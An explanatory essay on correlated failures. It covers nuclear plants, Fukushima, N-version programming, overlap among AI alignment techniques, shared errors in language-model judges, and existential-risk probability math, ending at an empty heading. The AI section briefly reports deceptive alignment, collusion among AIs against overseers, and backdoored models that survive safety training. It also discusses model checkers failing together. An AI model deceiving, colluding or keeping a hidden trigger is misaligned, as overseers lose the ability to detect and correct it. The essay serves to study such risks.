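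Common-cause failures have also become rarer. Ma and colleagues count about 33 a year in 1997–2001 and three a year in 2017–2020. This is good for plant safety, but it leaves analysts with less evidence about how often failures coincide. Even so, they have decades of records on pumps and valves from dozens of reactors, and nobody has comparable records for safeguards against global catastrophe.

### Fukushima

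Parameters estimated from ordinary breakdowns may be of little use for predicting the effects of a rare external shock. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. The plant's emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded generators and the switchgear that distributed their power, and at some reactors it also disabled the batteries. Without power, the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and the three reactors that had been running melted down.

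One earthquake both cut the grid connection and raised the wave that flooded the generators and the batteries. An analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of these three safeguards, as if they were independent, would have got a very small chance of losing all power. Much of the equipment stood in basements, where another generator of the same type would have flooded as well.

One generator kept supplying power because it stood on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of by the seawater pumps, which the wave had wrecked. Operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, which did not melt down. Its different location and cooling system gave more protection than several extra copies of the flooded generators would have.

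The US parameters would be a poor guide to such an accident, because analysts collect the events one reactor at a time, while the tsunami struck several at once. Idaho National Laboratory plans to study failures across reactors on the same site. Ma and colleagues mention a concern that the existing parameters would overstate such failures, since equipment at different reactors usually has less in common. That may be true of worn bearings and faulty maintenance, but a flood can reach every reactor on a coast. An analyst can give the flood its own node and probability in the fault tree, and keep β for causes that nobody can name.

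### Programs written by separate teams

Safeguards in different places can still share a design. Redundant hardware can work because two identical pumps may wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this success does not carry over directly to software, since copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs from the same specification, and a computer takes the majority answer. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), conjectured that teams working separately would be unlikely to make similar errors. He suggested that combining versions that had not been formally checked might both raise reliability and cut costs.

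Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the tests differed between versions so that they would not filter out the faults the versions had in common. The researchers then ran every version on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

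The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six versions of a program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only two were identical.

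*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because voting fails when a majority of versions fail on the same input, whether or not they contain the same fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs exposed them. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Knight and Leveson's versions failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments, which makes it hard to blame the joint failures on careless programming.

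A later experiment led by NASA settled much of the argument. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using methods similar to those used at UCLA, and one of the critics took part. The researchers again found that failures were not independent.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority of versions failed. One critic, Mark Joseph, replied that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree on it. If they give different wrong answers, the system can at least detect the problem. Knight and Leveson responded that a system giving no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on the use. An aircraft's controls have to keep working, but a laboratory can cancel a dangerous experiment if its reviewers disagree about it.

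Experiments of this kind can reveal dependence, but they cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Butler and Finelli make this argument for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 runs, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. Checking that figure directly would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

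### Techniques for aligning AI

AI developers have adopted defense in depth too, because no known technique makes an AI system reliably safe. Dung and Mai ask how far the available techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI rater that follows written principles.
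- Weak-to-strong generalization relies on a weaker supervisor to train a more capable AI.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a human split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

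They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Safety may require more money or a greater loss of performance than developers will accept. AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to fake good intentions. Several AIs may collude against the people overseeing them. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, may cause bad behavior in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as producing it. A model that behaves well in training may generalize dangerously to new situations.

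In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to that failure.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
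| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows in the table. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. These three techniques are the cheapest and the easiest to add to current training methods, but combining them would give a developer little protection from the other five failures.

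Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only failure they share is bad generalization, and debate can expose the early deception that might defeat representation engineering. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Scientist AI's only definite shared failure is its high cost, which it has in common with iterated amplification. But it needs a new design and training method, and it may not be compatible with the other techniques. It also offers no protection if developers refuse to pay for it.

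Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a technique with unusual failures over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as existing techniques. For example, suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, both fail 5% of the time. If it instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail only 2% of the time.

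The table cannot provide such numbers. Dung and Mai filled it in by judgment, using published research, and describe the analysis as exploratory. A "yes" means that the chance of failure is more than negligible, which could be 2% or 90%. Two techniques may also be vulnerable to the same condition without both failing in the same model. Some entries are debatable even by Dung and Mai's own account. They write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it in the table as prone to neither. Changing those entries would raise the technique's failures from two to four.

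Their choice of conditions probably overstates the overlap. They deliberately chose general problems that could affect many techniques and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that a judge finds falsehoods as persuasive as truths. They also left out monitoring and safety testing after training, which might catch failures that all seven techniques miss.

There is some experimental evidence that different techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave models a backdoor that made them misbehave when a prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, adversarial training and training on good examples could not reliably remove it, even in combination.

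### Errors that language models share

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program, because language models have made programs so cheap to write. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Both practices depend on different models making different mistakes. Researchers can measure whether they do much more easily than they can measure the overlap between alignment techniques.

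*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

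Models that answer a question wrongly would be expected to agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that agree on a supposed error may both be right. The agreement still matters when one model is used to check another, because a checker should catch tempting mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

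Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k models with an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if the models were independent. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong 9% of the time.

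"Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available. Newer ones may make fewer errors, but Kim's finding about accurate models gives no reason to expect their remaining errors to be more independent.

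The models' forecasts overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The result held without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

Correlations between pairs of safeguards can still understate how likely all of them are to fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often 67 models all get the same question wrong. No method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right, so this rate sets a minimum error rate, much like βq in the beta-factor model. For open-ended problems in mathematics, code and science, the rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times what pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions the rate was close to zero, perhaps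 partly because with so many models and so few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer.

Choosing models from different developers may do little to stop them accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having pairs of models judge the same claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

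Their formula explains why the benefit was so small. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term depends only on how often each model errs. When models err often, this term is large, and lowering ρ does little to reduce the probability of a shared error. A correlation of 0.1 raises that probability from 0.09 to 0.111 if both models are wrong 30% of the time, and from 0.0001 to about 0.0011 if both are wrong 1% of the time. Diversity therefore matters most for safeguards that are already reliable, and the modest gains that Gorbett and colleagues found may not carry over to them.

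Outside a test, nobody has an answer key for counting shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of them by asking two models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This count is a minimum, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

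Different developers may also depend on the same cloud and chip suppliers, which is another way for their models to fail together.

### What imperfect diversity is worth

Extra safeguards still reduce risk even when they can fail from the same cause. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on about one input in 1,400, while a group of three that voted failed on one in 25,000, about 17 times less often. If the versions had been independent and equally reliable, the group would have failed on only about one in 700,000. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 30. In the beta-factor example, a second safeguard makes complete failure nine times less likely, but a third adds almost nothing.

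The benefit was much smaller when the versions were poor. In an earlier UCLA experiment, single versions failed 27% of the time and groups of three failed 20% of the time, though the researchers may have chosen difficult inputs. Panels of language models have often done worse than their best member, because the weaker models outvote it.

Voting is a demanding test of diversity because it requires most members to be right, whereas defense in depth usually requires only one safeguard to work. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. If one correct objection were enough to stop a harmful action, the group would miss only 1.6% of cases, while the best model alone would miss 9.5%. However, one mistaken objection could also block a harmless action. Fewer harmless actions would be blocked if a shared cause made several models object to the same ones.

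Imperfect diversity therefore reduces risk if the new safeguard is added to everything already in place, but it can fail to do so if people give something up in exchange. Avizienis hoped that having several versions would allow less checking of each one. A developer who calculates a joint failure rate of one in a million, when the true rate is one in a thousand, may cut back on testing or release a more dangerous system, and end up with more risk than a single well-tested safeguard would have left.

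## How dependence between risks changes the total probability

An accident gets past a set of safeguards only if all of them fail, so safeguards that fail together give less protection. Existential risks usually combine differently, because a single catastrophe, such as a sufficiently lethal pandemic or an AI that escaped human control, could end humanity's prospects. The total risk is therefore the probability that at least one such catastrophe happens.

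Suppose humanity faces two of these risks this century, A and B, each with a probability of 10%. If they always coincide, the probability of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is 19%, and if they never coincide, it is 20%. The reason is a basic rule of probability:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If P(A) and P(B) are fixed, the probability that at least one disaster occurs depends only on the probability that both occur. Positive correlation makes it more likely that both occur, so the disasters are concentrated in fewer possible futures and the probability of at least one is lower.

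In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived limits on such totals from rules implicit in the work of George Boole. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the Fréchet bounds are

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The limits on the probability of at least one event, and on the probability of all of them, hold for any kind of dependence, and narrowing them requires some knowledge of how the events are related. For rare events, the limits on "at least one" are proportionally fairly close together, while the limits on "all" are very far apart. If two disasters each have a probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one is between one and two in a million. The chance of both could be anything from zero to one in a million, and if the two were independent, it would be one in a trillion.

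Positive correlation lowers the chance of at least one disaster if the individual probabilities stay fixed, but a shared cause usually raises those probabilities too. Suppose two disasters each have a probability of 10% in peacetime and 30% during a great-power war, and are otherwise independent. If the probability of war is 20%, each disaster has a marginal probability of 14%, and the chance of at least one is 25.4%. An analyst who used the 14% figures but assumed independence would get 26.0%, which is slightly too high. Ignoring the war and using 10% for each would give 19%, which is much too low.

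### What removing one risk achieves

If someone eliminates risk A and leaves B as likely as before, the total probability falls by the probability that A happens and B does not. For two 10% risks, the fall is 10 percentage points if they never coincide and 9 if they are independent. If they always coincide, the total does not fall, because B would still happen. But if A causes B, preventing A prevents both.

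Humanity can go extinct only once, so "coincide" here includes futures in which the second catastrophe would have caused extinction if the first had not. An estimate of the risk from one catastrophe can therefore mean different things. Suppose A and B are independent and equally likely to come first, and each would have a 10% chance of ending humanity if it were the only risk. With both present, each has a 9.5% chance of being the one that ends humanity. Removing A lowers the total risk by 9 percentage points, from 19% to 10%.

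The benefit of reducing one risk depends on humanity surviving the others. In a forum post about an experiment he ran with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, the philosopher Adam Elga describes two independent catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases that chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%. Participants in the experiment divided a budget among such risks too evenly, giving too little to the most dangerous ones.

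The effect shrinks when the risks are small, as Elga acknowledges and Toby Ord notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020). If the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the 90% is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the 99%.

### Ord's check on correlated risks

Ord compares risks by how much each contributes to total existential risk. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that this measure assumes existential catastrophes differ in probability but hardly in severity, since each destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. Ord mentions an exception, which is that some risks may be more likely in worlds with an unusually promising future. AI may be one such risk, because it could destroy humanity's potential or help fulfill it. A total of probabilities leaves out this correlation between the risk and what humanity stands to lose.

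In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". The reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* summarize his suggestion for proceeding without measuring this correlation. The analyst assumes in turn that the risks are independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated, and compares the results.

The table below applies this check to four invented risks of 10%, 3%, 3% and 2%. "Fully correlated" means a smaller risk occurs only in futures where every larger one would too. "Fully anti-correlated" means no two risks would occur in the same future.

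| Assumption | Total risk | Fall if the 10% risk is removed | Fall if one 3% risk is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.0% | 9.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Fully anti-correlated | 18% | 10 points | 3 points |

The total probability varies by less than a factor of two, and removing the 10% risk lowers it most under every assumption. The effect of removing a 3% risk is much less certain. It could lower the total by almost 3 percentage points, or not at all until someone has dealt with the largest risk. If Ord is right about positive correlation, the true values lie somewhere between those in the first two rows.

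It is unclear whether Ord's expectation is justified, or whether anyone can reliably estimate correlations between risks. Great-power conflict could raise several risks together, but a nuclear war might also set AI research back by decades and so make an AI catastrophe less likely that century. *A Critique of The Precipice* calls Ord's mathematics of combined risk "very solid" but doubts his input probabilities, because nobody can test long-range forecasts of unprecedented events. Ord's check varies only the correlations and takes each risk's probability as given, so it does not address this problem.

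### Disasters that humanity could survive separately

Some disasters might destroy humanity's future only in combination. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* defines a compound existential risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events, which need not be existential risks themselves. Positive correlation between the events raises this risk. If two disasters each have a 10% probability, the chance that both happen is 1% if they are independent and up to 10% if they are positively correlated.

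The second disaster also has to happen before the world has recovered from the first. Suppose each independently has a 1% chance of happening at some random time this century, and recovery takes ten years. The chance that both happen is one in 10,000, and the chance that they happen within ten years of each other is about one in 50,000. Such low probabilities help explain why Ord doubts arguments from double catastrophes unless something links the two disasters.

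*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes such a link. In its scenario, greenhouse gases warm the planet until extreme weather or signs that an ice sheet is about to collapse persuade governments to cool the Earth by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. This would be cheap, perhaps several billion dollars a year, and governments could have it working in roughly a decade. It would lower temperatures but leave the greenhouse gases in place.

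The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, the suppressed warming would return at around 2 °C per decade, which Baum and colleagues put at ten times the rate of warming when they wrote. This gives governments a strong reason to continue, and the arrangement is stable as long as someone is able to run it.

Then a pandemic or nuclear war causes society to collapse. How large a collapse it would take to stop the program depends on who runs it. If a single country did, a local disaster might be enough, but other countries could take over and phase the injections out gradually. If a broad international coalition were in charge, only a global catastrophe would stop the program. Baum and colleagues think that neither World War II nor the combination of World War I and the 1918 flu would have been enough, because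 countries such as the United States kept their industrial capacity.

The survivors of a global collapse would probably be farmers in isolated regions, working by hand as their fuel and fertilizer ran out. People have lived that way for most of history, but not in a climate that changed so fast. Without scientists to advise them, farmers might not know what to plant each year, and they might not have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out extinction, but they also think the survivors might adapt and eventually build a stronger civilization.

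In this scenario the collapse and the warming are almost perfectly correlated, because one causes the other. Injection spares humanity the warming in most futures, but brings it on suddenly in those where people are least able to cope. Whether this raises or lowers the total risk depends on four quantities:

- P(C) is the probability of a collapse large enough to stop the injections.
- r is the probability that climate change alone permanently destroys civilization if there is no collapse and no injection.
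- c is the probability that a collapse permanently destroys civilization without injection.
- d is the same probability with injection, when rapid warming follows the collapse.

Baum and colleagues assume that injection is safe while it continues, that it almost never stops without a collapse, and that it does not change the probability of a collapse. On these assumptions, their equations imply that injection lowers the risk if

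[1 − P(C)] · r > P(C) · (d − c)

Suppose r is 0.1%, c is 2% and d is 6%. If P(C) is 1%, injection removes a risk of 0.099% and adds one of 0.04%, so it lowers the total risk. If P(C) is 5%, it removes 0.095% and adds 0.2%, so it raises the total risk. The case for geoengineering can therefore depend on the probability of a nuclear war or pandemic, which a study of the climate alone would not include.

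Baum and colleagues recognize that each assumption is open to question. A cooler world might be more stable and better able to withstand a collapse. A dispute over the injections might instead start the war that stops them. They also suggest that a sudden warming could be too brief to melt ice sheets, especially if survivors managed to restart the program. But *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a later study of solar geoengineering, lists the breakdown of Atlantic Ocean currents and the release of carbon from permafrost among the possible results of stopping abruptly. It notes, however, continuing debate about how serious and how manageable such a shock would be.

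The scenario's biggest weakness is that it requires a very specific kind of collapse. The collapse must leave enough people alive for the warming to matter, yet prevent all of them from sending up planes or balloons with more particles before temperatures rise. To make this even less likely, Baum and colleagues propose giving several regions the ability to continue the injections. Lower emissions would also reduce the danger, because less suppressed warming would return.

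### Chains in which every step must occur

Many arguments about a single risk take the form of a chain, where catastrophe requires every step. A well-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers whether the following will all be true by 2070:

1. It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation.
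2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that are aligned, meaning that they do not seek power in unintended ways, than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned and highly damaging ways.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

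Carlsmith's original probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. As with the three layers of defense against extinction, each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them did not require the steps to be independent. The later probabilities are hard to estimate because a forecaster has to imagine a world where powerful AI exists, developers want to deploy it and alignment has proved hard, and then judge how likely the next step is in that world.

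Carlsmith also notes that a chain can mislead because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. Six steps at 90% give 53%, while ten steps at 90% give 35%. The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, lists an AI's awareness of its own situation as a separate precondition in a closely related argument. Catastrophe could also happen if one of Carlsmith's premises is false, so he treats his estimates as lower bounds.

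### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow, a health economist who posts on the EA Forum, argued that people who multiply single best guesses overlook how uncertain each guess is. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities on an adapted version of Carlsmith's steps, then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, the computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each question, and multiplied the answers together, so one forecast could combine the views of six people. Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has found no sign of alien civilizations.

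More than half of the artificial forecasts put the risk of catastrophe below 3%, while about 5% put it at 50% or higher. One low answer makes a whole chain improbable, and high answers can't offset it, because multiplying by a probability never increases the result. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each of n forecasts to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Very low forecasts reduce this figure far more than they reduce the ordinary average, which was about 9.6%.

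Readers objected that picking each answer separately at random treats a respondent's answers as unrelated. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a misaligned AI to be hard to stop, and random selection removes that correlation.

Dependence between steps can change the total probability a lot. Suppose two models of how AI will develop are equally credible. In one, each of six steps has a probability of 90%. In the other, each has a probability of 10%. The chain's probability is 0.9⁶, or 53.1%, in the first model and 0.1⁶, or one in a million, in the second. The overall probability is the average of these, 26.6%.

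A forecaster who averaged the models step by step would give each step a probability of 50% and multiply to get 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. (The match with Froolow's headline figure is a coincidence.) This calculation mostly describes worlds that neither model allows, where the optimistic model is right about some steps and the pessimistic one about others.

Froolow tested the objection by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The ordinary average of the results was 17.3% instead of 9.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Froolow accepted that random selection might have roughly halved the estimate, but thought this was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. The answers were more correlated than chance would predict, mostly on the question of whether alignment is hard.

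The choice of average mattered more than the random selection. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average multiplies the 1.6% by six, while keeping each person's answers together raises it by less than 50%. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to combine the opinions of equally well-informed people, though Ord and others have questioned this. But Froolow interprets the artificial forecasts as possible worlds, so the probability of an event is the ordinary average across those worlds, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example with two models, the geometric mean of the odds would give a risk of about 0.1%, despite a 50% chance that the risk is 53%.

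On Froolow's own interpretation, the estimate should therefore have been about 10%, or 17% with each respondent's answers kept together. Most of the simulated worlds have a low risk, which is compatible with both figures because a minority of very dangerous worlds accounts for much of the average. This finding also supports Froolow's advice to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in.

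### Correlation in the world and correlation in our uncertainty

In the example with two models, the six steps are independent within each model, so one step does not make the next more likely. They are correlated only for a forecaster who does not know which model is true, because each step that happens is evidence for the pessimistic one. After the first step, the probability of that model rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. The third step has a probability of 89%, and the remaining three are close to 90%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives 26.6% again, so Carlsmith's method gets the right answer if the forecaster updates properly at each step.

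Steps can also be correlated because they share a cause in the world. A sudden advance in AI might make systems both more tempting to deploy and harder to stop. Even someone who knew exactly how likely such an advance was would expect the two steps to be correlated, and slowing the advance would make both less likely. If the correlation comes only from uncertainty, there is no shared cause to act on. Research could show which model is true and so move the forecast to 53% or almost zero, but it would not itself make the world safer.

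A survey cannot easily separate these two kinds of correlation from a third possibility, that some people are gloomier than others. Mixing answers from different people may remove a bias if a respondent gives high answers to every question out of temperament, but if those answers follow from a coherent view of how AI will develop, mixing discards that view.

Uncertainty about a shared factor also changes the combined probability of separate catastrophes. Suppose two risks are 19% each if humanity is generally bad at handling dangerous technology and 1% each if it is generally good at it. Both possibilities are equally credible, and the risks are independent in either case. Each risk then averages 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.2%, slightly less than the 19% given by treating the two averages as independent. The chance of both is 1.8% instead of 1%, which matters if humanity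 could survive either one alone.

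## Bayesian networks and what they show about a shared cause

Several of the calculations above split the future into cases, such as good or poor cooperation, or review boards that worked or did not, and took a weighted average of the risk in each case. This is manageable with one shared factor and a few outcomes. When dozens of factors influence one another, analysts use Bayesian networks to organize the same calculation.

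A Bayesian network combines a graph with a set of tables. Each node in the graph is a variable, such as whether a war happens, and arrows run to it from its parents, the variables that influence it directly. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node's table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. To find the probability of a complete outcome, in which every variable has a particular state, the analyst takes one entry from each table and multiplies them:

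P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This equation is the factorization of the joint distribution, the full list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible outcomes, but if none has more than three parents, at most 160 probabilities determine the whole distribution. *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 3)* (Hermann and Lampesberger, 2026) adds that people can make these local judgments in the language of their own field. For example, an expert on pathogens can fill in one table without knowing anything about missiles.

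A Bayesian network can represent a fault tree, because an AND gate is a node whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. Tables in a network can also contain probabilities between zero and one. The review boards in ASI-PATH, for example, would become a parent of both "someone builds a seed AI" and "nobody contains it", and would change the probability of each without determining either.

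### One cause with two effects

Let G be a breakdown in relations between the great powers, with a probability of 0.3 this century. X and Y are two catastrophes that G makes more likely. The numbers are invented.

| | If G happens | If G does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of Y | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Arrows run from G to X and from G to Y, with none between X and Y, so the factorization is P(G) × P(X | G) × P(Y | G). Adding up the cases gives

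- P(X) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.044
- P(Y) = 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.031
- P(X and Y) = 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00254

If X and Y were independent, the chance of both would be 0.044 × 0.031, or 0.00136. The shared cause makes it 1.9 times as likely that both happen. It also lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 7.4% to 7.2%.

Suppose X happens. Futures with G account for 0.030 of X's total probability of 0.044, so the probability of G rises from 30% to 68%. The probability of Y then rises from 3.1% to 5.8% because X is evidence of G, although X does not cause Y. For someone who already knew that relations had broken down, the probability of Y would be 8% whether or not X happened. X and Y are therefore correlated only until someone learns the state of G.

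Researchers can use this to look for missing causes, at least among disasters frequent enough to be counted. If two kinds of disaster still coincide unusually often when G is held constant, G is not the whole explanation. They may have another shared cause, or one may cause the other.

The pattern reverses when two causes share an effect. Suppose war and drought are independent, each has a 10% chance in any year, and either is enough to cause a famine. In a famine year, the probability of war is 53%. Learning that there was a drought lowers it back to 10%, because the drought already explains the famine. Someone who studied only famine years would find that wars and droughts tend not to coincide, even though they are independent. Records that include only disasters can therefore mislead anyone looking for shared causes.

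### Observing and intervening

If the century ends without X, that is weak evidence that relations held, so the probability of G falls from 30% to 28% and that of Y from 3.1% to 3.0%. But if someone prevents X, perhaps by destroying every sample of a pathogen, its absence is not evidence about G, and the probability of Y stays at 3.1%.

In Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = no) is the probability of Y after observing that X did not happen, while P(Y | do(X = no)) is its probability after someone prevents X. To calculate the latter, the analyst deletes every arrow into X, sets X to "no" and leaves the other variables' probability tables unchanged. No arrow runs into G, so the analyst only has to set it to "no" to calculate the effect of removing it.

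| | X | Y | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4.4% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.25% |
| Prevent X | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Remove G | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.02% |

Removing G prevents neither catastrophe for certain, but it lowers the total risk about as much as ruling out X altogether.

These results depend on the arrows, which probabilities alone cannot establish. An analyst who somehow knew how often X and Y coincide, but had never thought of G, might draw an arrow from X to Y. The table for Y would then give it a probability of 5.8% with X and 3.0% without X. This network gives the correct probability for every combination of X and Y, but it wrongly implies that preventing X would make Y less likely. That error is small here because X is rare. More seriously, the network omits G, so nobody using it would consider the one action that reduces both risks.

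Hermann and Lampesberger build this distinction into software for monitoring risks such as the failure of an instant-payments service. They mark the nodes where someone could intervene, because an operator who knows that a failure has become likely may still not know what to do about it. They also give every outcome a "safe" state, because nothing is wrong most of the time and a model that begins with the accident cannot use those quiet periods as evidence.

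### Adding decisions

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes and value nodes added. A decision node represents a choice, and a value node represents what the decision maker wants to gain or avoid. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision maker will know when choosing. The analyst calculates the expected value of each option and picks the option with the highest.

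Suppose a government can afford one of two programs. Diplomacy would prevent half of all breakdowns in relations. Biosecurity would halve the probability of X whether or not relations broke down. If either catastrophe would be a total loss, diplomacy leaves a risk of 5.1% and biosecurity 5.2%, so the government would probably choose the cheaper program.

A government that knew in advance whether relations would break down could choose diplomacy if so and biosecurity if not, which would lower the risk to 4.4%. A perfect forecast of the shared cause would therefore reduce the risk by another 0.7 percentage points, though only by improving the government's choice, and a real forecast would reduce it by less.

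### Mapping the arguments about AI risk

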